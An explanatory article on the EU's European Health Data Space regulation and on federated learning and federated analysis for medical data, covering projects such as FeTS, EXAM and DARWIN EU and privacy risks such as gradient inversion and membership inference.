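Doctors have less say than patients. The English GPs whose objections stopped Foresight were controllers of their patients' records, but a hospital or large practice in the EU will have to supply the data once the access body has issued a permit. The body can fine providers for each day of delay if they deliberately withhold data or miss the deadline. Article 50 exempts individuals and companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, unless national law includes them. Many family doctors may therefore stay outside the system, which spares them paperwork but could leave their patients out of the training data.

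### When the rules take effect

Under Article 105, the regulation applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General provisions, including the articles on storage and foreign access. Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have adopted the main technical rules for secondary use |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits, secure environments and the opt-out. Doctors across the EU can exchange patient summaries and prescriptions |
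| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. Doctors can exchange scans, test results and hospital discharge reports |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU, the network that links the national bodies |

The storage articles therefore take effect two years before the permits they protect. The 2031 date matters for checking whether a model is fair. France's SNDS has no information on education or occupation, and holders elsewhere that have it need not supply it until then. A developer who wants to know whether a cancer model works badly for poor women may have to wait for the data or do without it.

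Much of the regulation's detail is still missing. ICT&health's *EHDS* reports that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had published three implementing acts, its binding technical rules, on exchanging records across borders, identifying patients and staff, and describing datasets. A draft act on HealthData@EU was open for comment until 29 September, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The European Commission (2026) has also adopted the act on the EHDS Board, where national authorities will try to apply the regulation consistently.

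The act on secure processing environments, the most important for security, is due by 26 March 2027. But in April 2026 Hela Ghariani, the Health Data Hub's director, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the Commission's calendar ran to the middle of that year, and that detailed talks on security had not begun. National authorities can meanwhile consult the non-binding *Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) from TEHDAS2, a joint European project. It separates the requirements for individual environments from a later stage in which environments work together.

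Member states also have to adapt their national laws to the regulation. In *Bulletin de l'EDiHL*, a yearly review of European digital health law, De Grove-Valdeyron and Bories (2026) cover recent legislation in Italy and Ireland and mention important texts in Spain and Belgium. France still has to decide by law how the Health Data Hub and the CNIL will share the work of its access body. The Health Data Hub's *Les détenteurs de données à l'ère de l'EEDS* gives the programme for a meeting with data holders on 15 December 2026. It includes workshops on delays, fees and intellectual property, which suggests that many data holders are still working out what they will have to do under the regulation.

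Under the Digital Omnibus, which was before the EU's legislators in 2026, whether coded data count as personal would also depend more on who holds them. This matters because the regulation's download rule depends on whether data are personal. The Lyon company might argue that coded mammograms are not personal in its hands, so it may download them. The access body could answer that it holds the key and that the data are personal when it releases them. The access body's answer seems stronger, but the company could also use its argument to contest a fine, which applies to users who extract "personal electronic health data". The legislators could avoid the dispute by explicitly banning the download of coded records.

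### Storage in Europe, with an exception

Ghariani argued for stricter hosting rules while governments were discussing the regulation. She told the inquiry that in 2021 and 2022 few of her European counterparts shared French worries about hosting. With support from a few countries, France obtained a rule requiring access bodies to store the data in Europe, which she called a symbolic victory. But it did not obtain anything like the French law that requires a SecNumCloud host, which can resist foreign orders.

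Article 87 requires access bodies, trusted data holders and any company working for them to store and process personal health data inside the EU when they prepare the data and make them available. They may use a country outside the EU if the Commission has found that it protects personal data adequately. According to a Council of the EU note on the negotiations, this exception came from the Council's own text, and so from the member states' governments. Ghariani said France would not use it.

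| Where an access body keeps the records | Does Article 87 allow it? | Could an American order reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| A French company's servers near Paris | Yes | Only if the company does enough business in the United States |
| Servers in Frankfurt run by an American company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| An American company's servers in Virginia | Probably, if the company belongs to the Data Privacy Framework | Yes |
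| Servers in a country without an adequacy decision | No | Only if American law binds the host |

If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework in the *Latombe* appeal, access bodies could no longer use the servers in Virginia. They could keep using the ones in Frankfurt, which European regulators can inspect more easily, but the host would still have to obey its home country's courts. French judges examined this legal risk in the Microsoft cases.

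Article 89, on access by foreign governments, covers only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics. Access bodies and users must take reasonable measures to prevent transfers of this data that would conflict with EU or national law. They may generally comply with a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement, or if it is specific, gives reasons and is open to review by a court that can weigh European interests. The article does not mention cloud companies, which are the most likely to receive such orders.

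For coded patient records, Article 90 refers back to the GDPR and lets countries add conditions on transfers abroad. These records most need protection from foreign orders, but the new regulation gives them little beyond the storage rule. Anonymous statistics about a rare disease can also identify someone, so the extra rule for anonymous data has some value, but it is odd that these data get the stronger wording.

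The regulation also limits applications from abroad. Under Article 91, a company established in the United States can apply only if the Commission has found that Europeans can access American health data on terms no stricter than the EU's, or, from 2035, if the United States has joined the network. The company's French subsidiary could presumably apply like any other European firm.

### When a strict country has to share with a lenient one

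At the April hearing, Latombe asked Ghariani how France could share records with Hungary, or any other country that chose to apply only the minimum, when French law requires more. She replied that the French access body would have to say it did not wish to share data with bodies with lower standards. She expected applicants to challenge such refusals and the courts to settle the matter over time. She also hoped the implementing acts would confirm a strict country's right to refuse.

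As it stands, the regulation does not clearly grant that right. Article 68 obliges an access body to grant a permit if the applicant meets the listed conditions, which do not include the quality of another country's host. The body must also consider risks to national and public security, and France could argue that a foreign government's access to its health records is such a risk. But under recital 52, countries may not add conditions to secondary use except for the few sensitive categories, and mammograms are not in those categories.

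Recital 93 does not support France's position either. It describes storage in the EU as something countries may require unless an adequacy decision applies, which suggests that they cannot require it when one does. Article 87 is firmer and carries more legal weight than a recital, but it concerns where data is stored, and France and a more lenient country would disagree about who owns the host.

Ghariani is probably right that the regulation lets France hold its own servers to a higher standard. France could also grant the permit and keep the records at home, which would be better than refusing. Article 73 does not require it to send the records to Budapest, and a Hungarian team could log in to the French environment instead. This fits Recital 80, under which authorities should bring questions to the data where possible.

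This solution doesn't work when a project has to train on several countries' records together. Under Article 75, the Commission may run a shared environment if at least two national contact points ask for one, but France would want to know who hosts it. Latombe noted that the EU had recently chosen Scaleway as one of four cloud suppliers for its agencies, so a host that France trusts is possible, though Scaleway still lacks the French qualification. If France stayed out, the Lyon company could train only on Finnish and Portuguese women's records, and its program might work less well in Lyon.

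### Larger datasets and weaker hosts

A common minimum could bring far more patients into one dataset. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 55 patients in Finland and 4,500 in the EU. The DEEP.PISTE cohort in Gard-Lozère contained 3,177 confirmed breast cancer cases, and ten regions of that size would supply almost 32,000. The variety of the data may help more than the number of patients, because a model trained on scans from many machines and populations is less likely to fail on a new machine or population.

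Training data from more countries is not automatically better. If one country invites women for screening every two years and another every three, a "missed" cancer means something different in each, and a model trained on both may treat differences between the programmes as differences between tumours. Article 78 helps somewhat by requiring datasets built with public money to carry a quality label, which covers completeness, the population included and checks for bias. Access bodies must still offer datasets with the poorest rating, so developers have to read the labels and act on them.

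Supporters also expect economic gains. *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, describes the system as a foundation for European leadership in health data, including for AI. That may be true, and a single application form would certainly save small companies work, but patients benefit only if hospitals can afford the resulting products.

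The main security objection is that pooled records are only as safe as the environment that holds them. If the Lyon project covers 200,000 women in each of the three countries, a break-in at one national environment would expose 200,000 women, while a break-in at a shared one would expose all 600,000. If the project went to the cheapest host that met the minimum security requirements, women in the most careful country would lose the protection their own government had paid for. Strict security rules in the act on secure environments would reduce this danger considerably, because most of it comes from ordinary attackers and has little to do with the host's nationality.

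The regulation also requires the access body to delete a project's records within six months of the permit's expiry, though it may keep the formula for rebuilding the dataset. Deleting the records is safer than keeping a permanent European database, but security measures that were sound at the start of a twenty-year permit will be badly out of date by its end.

Critics of centralisation also object that an official body decides on behalf of patients who may never hear of the project. Article 71 does not require countries to let patients refuse companies while accepting universities, so a patient who distrusts companies might opt out of everything. Asking for consent project by project would give patients more control, but people who answer such requests tend to differ from those who do not, so the training data would be less representative.

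Patients will at least be able to see what the access bodies approve. Each body must publish applications soon after they arrive, and must publish permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days. With such a list, GPs in England would have learned of Foresight before its training began. Access bodies must also cooperate with patients' representatives, but the regulation does not give them a vote. A country could offer patients and GPs seats on the committee that assesses applications.

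## Federated learning: training across hospitals without pooling the records

If France declined to send its mammograms to a shared European environment, the company in Lyon could leave the images in France, Finland and Portugal and send its model to each country instead. In federated learning, several sites train one model but keep their own records and share only changes to the model. There would then be no shared copy of the images to steal.

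Google engineers developed federated learning for mobile phones, whose owners might not want a company to store everything they type. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and published the algorithm that hospital projects still usually start from. Its supporters in health care have had different aims. Owkin, a French AI company, promoted it as a way to train on hospital records that nobody would agree to pool. European medicines regulators chose a related design, federated analysis, for studying medicines. InterHop and other opponents of the Health Data Hub wanted decentralised storage under local control, and national research using data stored that way would need methods of this kind.

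### One round of federated averaging

In federated averaging, a central server holds the current version of the model's parameters, and the hospitals improve it in rounds.

1. The server sends the current parameters to the hospitals taking part.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a fixed number of passes, adjusting the parameters after every small batch of patients.
3. Each hospital sends back its adjusted parameters and the number of patients it used.
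4. The server averages the versions, weighting each hospital by its share of the patients, and starts the next round from the result.

For each parameter, the server calculates

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃ + …

where w₁ is the value the first hospital reached, n₁ is its number of patients, and n is the total for all hospitals. With three hospitals, one round could look like this:

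| Hospital | Patients | Weight | Local value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.0 | | **0.38** |

All three hospitals start the next round from 0.38, including hospital A, where training on its own records had given 0.50. The server does the same for every other parameter, and an image model can have millions.

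The hospitals must start each round from the same version of the model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to read handwritten digits, each on a different sample of 600 images, and then averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged model was far worse than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but clearly better than both when they had started from the same ones.

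If each hospital took a single training step over all its records before the server averaged the results, the average would be exactly the step that training on pooled records would take. But a good model can need thousands of steps, each requiring an exchange of parameters. In Google's experiments, doing more training between exchanges cut their number by a factor of 10 to 100.

### What goes wrong when hospitals differ

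Training longer at each hospital between rounds of averaging reduces the number of rounds needed but can bias the model. Suppose two hospitals with 10,000 patients each train a model in which one parameter measures how much heart failure raises a patient's risk. The first hospital has treated 100 people with heart failure, and the value that best fits their records is 0. The second has treated 900, and the value that best fits theirs is 1. Training on the pooled records would give about 0.9, because 900 of the 1,000 heart failure patients are from the second hospital. But if each hospital trains until the model fits its own patients, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5 in every round, because the hospitals have the same total number of patients and so get equal weight.

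Engineers call this client drift. Differences in equipment can cause it as well as differences in patients, for example if one hospital's scanner produces brighter images. Inconsistent coding is harder to deal with, because if one hospital records suspected cancers as confirmed ones, the sites' labels conflict and no averaging method can fix that.

Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) may have seen drift when they trained a model to outline bowel cancer on microscope slides at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig (*Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*). Cologne and Essen trained on slides from Cologne, while Leipzig trained on slides from Munich and had the lowest test score. The researchers suggest three alternatives to plain averaging: FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedBN. The table lists these alongside two simpler remedies.

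| Remedy | What changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter local training | The server averages more often | More rounds and more data traffic |
| FedProx | Local training adds a penalty for moving far from the server's version | Holds hospitals back when their patients are alike |
| SCAFFOLD | Each hospital estimates how its changes differ from the average and corrects for it | About twice as much data to send |
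| FedBN | Each hospital keeps its own version of the layers that rescale signals inside the model | A hospital that joins later has no such layers yet |
| Common preparation | All sites use the same software and instructions to prepare their records | Staff time before training starts |

The specialised algorithms do not reliably beat plain averaging. In *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction* (2026), a simulation with survey data from Ghana, FedProx did slightly worse than plain averaging when the sites were alike. It also did worse in *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025), a simulation in which models measured spinal angles on medical images. A project would have to try several methods on its own hospitals' records, retraining the model each time.

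### Three early hospital projects

Early in the pandemic, in March 2020, the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham built a model to help emergency doctors predict which patients would soon need oxygen or a ventilator. The chipmaker Nvidia then organised 20 institutions on four continents to retrain it. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports that recruitment began in June and that the new model, EXAM, was public by the end of October, which is fast for a project across so many legal systems.

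The model in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) uses a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. It gives scores between 0 and 1 for the oxygen support the patient will need within 24 and 72 hours. The paper measures the model's accuracy by the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who needed a treatment than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

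The sites had 16,148 cases between them. Models that each site trained alone had an average AUC of 0.795 on the site's own patients but only 0.667 across all the sites. The federated model reached 0.920. Some of that gain was easy to achieve because a few sites had fewer than 100 cases, too few to train a good model alone. A small hospital's realistic alternative is to borrow a large hospital's model, and the federated model also beat models from five Boston-area sites.

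The model reached an AUC of 0.944 for the 24-hour prediction at three hospitals that had not taken part in training. At the largest of them, it identified 95% of the patients who went on a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and it wrongly flagged 12% of the others. This is good evidence that training on data from more hospitals improves a model's performance at new ones. But all three hospitals are in Massachusetts and belong to the group that built the original model, so a hospital in Marseille, for example, should expect weaker results.

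**FeTS.** Glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour, affects about three people in 100,000. Surgeons and radiotherapists need its borders marked on an MRI scan, which is slow work for an expert. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to draw these borders, using data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents.

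These totals include more than the federated training. Forty-nine hospitals trained the model on their own computers, six held out their cases for testing, and 16 had contributed only to a public collection of 231 cases. Since sites also set aside a fifth of their cases to check the model, the final version learned from roughly 4,600 patients, still an unusually large number for this disease.

The team compared the model's outlines with experts' using the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 points and they share 80, the score is 0.8. At the six hospitals held out of training, the federated model outscored one trained only on the public cases by 27% on the part of the tumour that surgeons remove and by 16% on the whole tumour.

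A version of the model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites did about as well on unseen scans as the final one, which was trained on more than twice as many cases. Pati and colleagues point out that the earlier version differed from the experts no more than experts differ from one another. They also found no significant difference between the final model and a combination of four models that the largest centres had trained separately. Large centres could therefore get much of the benefit by exchanging finished models once.

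The work continued as a competition in which teams compare ways of averaging on the same scans and test how well their models work at many sites, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026) reports that the best of six teams in the 2024 edition reached a Dice score of 0.75 for the whole tumour.

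Patients with triple-negative breast cancer, which is rare and aggressive, usually have chemotherapy before surgery, but doctors cannot easily predict who will benefit. Owkin (2023) trained a model to predict this with Institut Curie in Paris, Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon, Gustave Roussy in Villejuif and the Oncopole in Toulouse. The slides stayed in the hospitals, and the software kept a tamper-resistant record of every operation. The company reports 650 patients, while the abstract of the published study, *Federated learning for predicting histological response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* (2023), gives 676.

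Models trained jointly across hospitals predicted the response to chemotherapy better than models trained at one hospital. They also matched the best existing method, which requires experts to mark up the slides by hand first, so the main gain was in pathologists' time. The abstract calls the work a proof of concept, which is fairer than the "breakthrough" in Owkin's press release.

### What hospitals lose by not pooling

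None of these projects could directly measure how much model performance the hospitals lost by keeping their records separate, because nobody had the pooled records to train on. Pati and colleagues rely instead on their earlier simulations, in which federated and pooled training gave almost identical results for brain tumours.

Newer comparisons are less uniform. The table includes the German deployment, the two simulations and *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (2026), whose models used CT scans to predict whether pancreatic cancer had spread.

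| Task | Measure | One site alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer slides, three German hospitals | Dice score, higher is better | Lower than federated | 0.754 | 0.719 |
| Spinal angles, one hospital with few images | Average error, lower is better | 16.5° | 6.9° | 7.0° |
| Malaria, simulated sites that are alike | Area under the precision-recall curve, higher is better | Not compared | 0.8852 | 0.8854 |
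| Spread of pancreatic cancer, patients in Berlin | Balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The German model was trained on only 12 cases, so the apparent advantage of federated learning could easily be chance. The team used public slides that it had distributed to the hospitals rather than the hospitals' own patient records. The deployment mainly showed that the connection works. The hospitals and the server in Darmstadt all connect outwards to a relay computer, so no hospital has to open its firewall. Babendererde and colleagues present not having to involve hospital IT departments as an advantage, but a security team would probably want to know about a program that trains on patients' slides and exchanges data with computers outside the hospital.

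In the pancreatic study, pooled training worked best overall. The study's summary that federated training "recovers much" of the difference doesn't fit the Berlin patients, for whom the federated model did worse than guessing. Even the pooled model did barely better than guessing for them, so the task may be too hard for the available scans.

*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026), a systematic review, finds that federated imaging models often reach 85–95% of the performance of models trained on pooled data. Only 13% of the studies it covers report use in real clinical settings. Models based on health records face more obstacles because hospitals document and code care differently.

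*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used the records of 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC of a small neural network by 0.06, but that of logistic regression, a much simpler model, by only 0.002. The large gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. Before joining a federation, a hospital should therefore check whether a simple model trained on its own records would be good enough.

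### DARWIN EU and federated analysis

Many questions about health records can be answered without training a model. For example, a regulator who wants to know how often a medicine causes a side effect needs counts. In federated analysis, a coordinator sends the same query to several databases and collects only summary results. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) set up its network for this, DARWIN EU, in 2022 on the recommendation of a task force of European regulators, according to EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)*.

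1. Each data partner, such as a hospital, insurer or disease registry, has already converted its records to the OMOP common data model, in which a disease or medicine has the same code everywhere.
2. EMA asks a question. The coordination centre, at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, writes a study plan and the program that will answer it.
3. Each partner obtains any local approval it needs and runs the program on its own system.
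4. The partners send back totals, and the centre combines them in a report.

EMA used this procedure to study clozapine, a medicine for severe schizophrenia that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Doctors are thought to prescribe it too rarely, partly because patients need frequent blood tests. EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* (2026) describes a study of more than 40,000 patients in five databases, which found that the side effect was very rare and mostly occurred in the first two months of treatment. Based on this and other evidence, EMA's safety committee recommended less frequent tests.

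Adding counts from separate databases gives the same result as pooling the records, as long as no patient appears twice. If three databases contain 20 cases among 10,000 patients, 45 among 15,000 and 10 among 5,000, the overall rate is 75 in 30,000, or 0.25%. Other statistics, such as medians, cannot be combined so simply, and a program that returns only totals cannot train an image model.

By February 2026 the network had 40 partners in 18 European countries, with records on more than 250 million people. Half of its studies took less than 4.8 months from approval of the study plan to results. Local review boards take 14 to 78 days to approve a study, though eight partners have a standing approval that avoids the wait. But regulators often want answers within weeks. Only about 30% of the study requesters who replied to a survey said the results had supported a formal decision.

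The design also makes the coordinator easier to replace. EMA sought bids until June 2026 for the next contract to run the centre. If another organisation wins, it will have to take over the programs and the contacts with partners, but no patient records will have to move. The Health Data Hub, by contrast, has to move hundreds of projects to change its host.

But federation does not determine who holds the records at each site. *Trends in prescription opioid use in Europe*, a DARWIN EU study, used the Bordeaux university hospital's own data warehouse and Belgian and German databases from IQVIA. IQVIA is an American company, so US authorities could order it to hand over data. In France, EMA also relies on the Health Data Hub, so InterHop went to court over DARWIN EU despite its federated design.

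Researchers elsewhere are adopting the same approach. *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* (2025) draws on a study across 52 databases, twice as many as earlier studies in the same research community. *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)* introduces a British network with seven partners and about 57 million records, roughly the number of people in Foresight's training data.

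### Rare diseases and small hospitals

Rare diseases are the strongest case for federated learning because no single hospital has enough patients. FeTS included hospitals on six continents, which could hardly have pooled their scans under one set of laws. The need is growing. *Realising precision oncology through shared real-world data infrastructure* (2026) notes that biomarker tests have divided common cancers into rare subtypes, leaving individual hospitals with too few cases of each.

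Very small patient numbers also cause problems for federated learning itself. A disease that affects one in 100,000 people would have about 55 patients in Finland. If five hospitals each treated 11 of them and set aside a fifth for testing, as in FeTS, each would test the model on two patients, so its local score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The hospitals would have to combine their results to get a meaningful score. A model update based on the other nine patients could also reveal more about each of them than one based on thousands.

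Federated analysis is also limited by what the connected records contain. Some people who had requested DARWIN EU studies on complex and rare diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, told EMA that routine records contained less information than specialised disease registries, which made it difficult to draw conclusions. Connecting more databases of the same kind would add patients but not the missing information.

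Small hospitals have the most to gain from federated training but the fewest staff to do the work. In FeTS, each hospital needed a technical lead, a computer able to train the model, and experts to outline tumours. Of the sites that trained the model, 88% used a dedicated workstation. Security officers interviewed the organisers and could inspect the code. Pati and colleagues call the work required of hospitals a "huge roadblock" unless automated tools reduce it.

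A slow hospital delays the others, because the server usually waits for every hospital to finish a round before it averages their results. If two hospitals finish a round in three minutes and another needs 20, 100 rounds take 33 hours instead of five. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (2026) cites a melanoma project whose experiments took several days, partly because of such delays. The server could skip slow hospitals, but these are likely to be small, and the model would then represent their patients less well.

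Federated averaging weights sites by patient numbers, which favours large sites. EXAM's largest site had 2,994 cases and its smallest 24, according to the supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, so the largest would get about 19% of the total weight and the smallest 0.15%. The small site benefits if its patients resemble those at the other sites. If they do not, the averaged model will barely reflect them, and the hospital would find this out only by testing the model on its own patients.

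A public body could offset much of the cost by providing computers and engineers for small hospitals, perhaps through a shared regional service. The service would need access to several hospitals' records, which would bring back some centralisation, but much less than a national database would.

### One patient's records in several places

Federated averaging assumes that each site holds complete examples, with both the input and the outcome, as hospitals do when they each have their own scans with expert outlines. It does not work for the woman in the Gard, because her mammogram is at the screening centre and her insurance claims are at Cnam. Each site's model would learn from only half a record, and averaging the two models would not help.

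Vertical federated learning is a method for such cases. The screening centre would run the first part of the model on the mammogram and send the resulting list of numbers to Cnam. Cnam would run the last part, compare the prediction with the claims and send back a correction so that both could adjust their parts.

However, both sides must know which list belongs to which woman, so they still need a common code for each patient. The linkage procedure with temporary codes would remain, along with much of the administrative work that people hoped to avoid. The method is also at an early stage. *Hybrid one-shot and vertical federated learning framework for privacy-preserving brain tumor classification* (2026) tested it on one dataset artificially divided into five parts, and a radiologist reviewed only 50 cases.

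It would be simpler for Cnam to send the screening centre one fact per woman: whether she had a cancer operation within two years. The centre could then train on complete examples and join a federation with other screening centres. Sharing this one fact would avoid sharing much more data, and it would probably be easier to explain to patients than either a national database or vertical federated learning.

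Records split across providers also distort federated analysis. *Characterizing clinically recognized hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in six European countries using real-world data* (2026), a DARWIN EU study of a heart disease, used some databases that covered only general practice or only hospitals and others that combined the two. A low figure in one country could therefore mean that the disease is rarer there or that doctors diagnose it somewhere the database does not cover. Adding the totals also counts patients twice if they appear in two databases.

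### Finding errors in records nobody can see

Researchers in a federation can't open a strange scan as they could with pooled records, so they have to infer what is wrong from scores. In FeTS, a site with 46 cases had supplied wrongly drawn tumour outlines. Serious errors had shown up during training because they lowered the overall score, but this site's errors had too little effect to notice. Pati and colleagues found them only afterwards, when they saw that the model scored unusually low at that site. A small sample of scans that the site had shared contained similar errors.

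The bad outlines did not appear to harm the final model, though nobody knows how much better it would have been without them. The same mistake at a site with 3,000 cases could have done real damage. The team recommends automatic alerts when a site's score falls, which would detect a problem sooner, but someone at the hospital would still have to find the cause.

Much of the work is therefore preparation. FeTS gave every site the same software to align scans and remove everything except the brain, along with written instructions and training sessions on how to outline tumours. Of the sites that answered a survey, 96% considered the instructions essential. *EXAM* avoided some of this work by choosing inputs that hospitals record in similar ways, such as blood tests, and leaving out doctors' impressions. This suits an emergency but rules out the free-text notes that could be useful for many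 diseases.

Some hospitals never record certain items, and the usual solution is to fill the gaps with estimates. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (2026) instead uses 30 health facilities to evaluate a model built from separate modules, so that a clinic without a particular test can still take part. Neither solution makes up for inconsistent definitions. *Putting the I in AML* (2026), a review of AI for leukaemia, notes that federation "does not harmonize data".

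### Testing a model without a pooled test set

Each hospital can test the shared model on its own patients and report a performance measure such as AUC, but averaging these results can mislead. Suppose the model scores a sick patient at 0.4 and a healthy one at 0.2 in hospital A, and a sick patient at 0.9 and a healthy one at 0.6 in hospital B. Each hospital reports a perfect AUC of 1 because the model ranks its sick patient above its healthy one. Across the two hospitals, however, the model ranks B's healthy patient above A's sick one, so it orders only three of the four pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly, an AUC of 0.75. If both hospitals treated everyone who scored above 0.5, they would miss the sick patient in A and treat the healthy one in B.

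Hospitals can evaluate a shared model without sharing patient records. Each hospital reports how many sick and how many healthy patients fall into each narrow band of scores, and a server adds up the counts. They can do the same for older women or women with dense breasts, provided that every site records age and density in the same way. Counts for smaller groups can reveal more about the people in them, which limits how finely the hospitals can divide patients.

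Totals can show that a model misses more cancers in one group, but not why. To find out, a radiologist would want to look at the missed tumours from several hospitals side by side. FeTS dealt with this by making an exception to its principle of not pooling records. The team collected 332 of the 590 test cases in one place to spare the hospitals further work, and used them to compare versions of the model.

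That seems a sensible compromise for Europe as well. Hospitals could train models on millions of records without moving them and pool a few thousand, chosen to cover different regions, scanners and groups of patients, in a secure environment for testing. A thief could steal far less from this pool than from a complete database, and an independent team could check a company's model before hospitals bought it. The hospitals would have to keep the test patients out of training, or the test would overstate the model's performance.

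The European Health Data Space could complicate the training itself. If the company in Lyon trained for 100 rounds in the French, Finnish and Portuguese secure environments, 300 updates would leave them. Under the regulation, it is unclear whether sending an update to a server after each round counts as a download, which the access body would have to review. If it does, staff could not meaningfully review 300 lists of millions of numbers. They would need to set a rule in advance for what an update may contain, based on how much someone could learn from it about the patients.

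## What federated learning can leak, and how it is protected

A model update computed from a single patient's data can contain that patient's whole record, while one computed from thousands of scans is usually hard to interpret.

### From an update back to a record

Suppose a small model predicts a patient's risk by multiplying her age by one parameter and her blood pressure by another, then adding both results to a third parameter. Each training step changes the first parameter in proportion to the prediction error times her age, the second in proportion to the error times her blood pressure, and the third in proportion to the error alone.

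If a hospital trains on one woman aged 58 with a blood pressure of 140, the three changes might be 34.8, 84 and 0.6. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third to get her age and blood pressure. If the hospital adds a second patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 120, the combined changes might be 6.8, 36 and 0.2. The same division then gives an age of 34 and a blood pressure of 180, which match neither patient.

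Image models have many layers, so division is rarely enough. In gradient inversion, the attacker instead starts with an image of random noise and calculates the update the model would produce from it. The attacker then adjusts the image to bring that update closer to the hospital's real one, and after thousands of adjustments the image may resemble the patient's scan. Whoever controls the server that coordinates the training is well placed to try this, because the server has the version of the model the hospital started from. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* describes the usual assumption of an "honest but curious" server, which follows the procedure but studies whatever it receives.

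An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on people with HIV, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. This attack is called membership inference. The attacker trains his own models, measures how much more confident their predictions are on records used in training than on new ones, and looks for the same pattern in the hospitals' model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that this works best on overfitted models, which fit their training examples much better than new cases. The attack also works on a finished model, without access to any update, but the attacker must already have the person's record or something close to it.

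The final model can also repeat parts of its training data, as could happen with Foresight. Federated training does not prevent this, because the model has learned from the same patients as one trained on pooled records. The European Data Protection Supervisor therefore warns, in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), against assuming that the updates or the final model are anonymous.

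### Which attacks work under realistic conditions

Early demonstrations of gradient inversion produced close copies of training images, often from simple models and very small batches. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested it on modern models, but still under conditions that favored the attacker. The attacking server saw each participant's update separately and knew the correct label of every image. In most tests, the participant had trained on one image for one step.

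| Model | Images behind the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, a modern image classifier | 1 | Partly recognisable |
| Swin-T | 2 | Almost pure noise |
| Four other modern classifiers | 1 | Noise, or faint colours at most |
| Three models that locate objects in pictures | 1 | Nothing recognisable in normal training |
| ResNet-18, "pre-activation" version, tiny images | 16 | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, original version, tiny images | 16 | Nothing recognisable |

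An update computed from several passes over thousands of scans gives an attacker much less to work with than one computed from a single image. An honest but curious server therefore seems unlikely to reconstruct scans from a large hospital that trains a modern model. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but they worked hard to strengthen the attack before reporting that it failed.

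The result is less reassuring for small hospitals. The tests used everyday photographs, and the researchers warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks, low-resolution images and pre-activation designs, resemble the ones they could break. They also did not test attackers who know in advance what the images should look like. Such knowledge helps with medical images because chest X-rays look much alike, so the attacker has to recover only the differences. Earlier researchers did reconstruct medical images, but Valadi and colleagues note that they relied heavily on this prior knowledge.

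The tests also exclude a malicious server. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes a curious server from a malicious one, which changes the model it sends out so that the hospitals' updates reveal more. A hospital can detect many such changes by inspecting the model, but someone has to write the check and run it every round.

Tests on medical models are beginning to cover several attacks together. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, from July 2026, studies four centres that train a model to turn MRI scans into artificial CT scans. One simulated attacker is a curious server that tries to rebuild the MRI scans. Another uses the centres' updates to determine whether a given pair of MRI and CT scans was in any centre's training set. This attacker must already have both scans, so he would learn only that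 the patient took part, which matters little unless taking part reveals a disease.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports that one family of defences against membership inference usually cuts the attack's accuracy to 50–55%, where guessing gives 50%. But average accuracy can be this low even when the attack succeeds almost every time on a few patients with unusual records, so hospitals should also report results for the most exposed patients.

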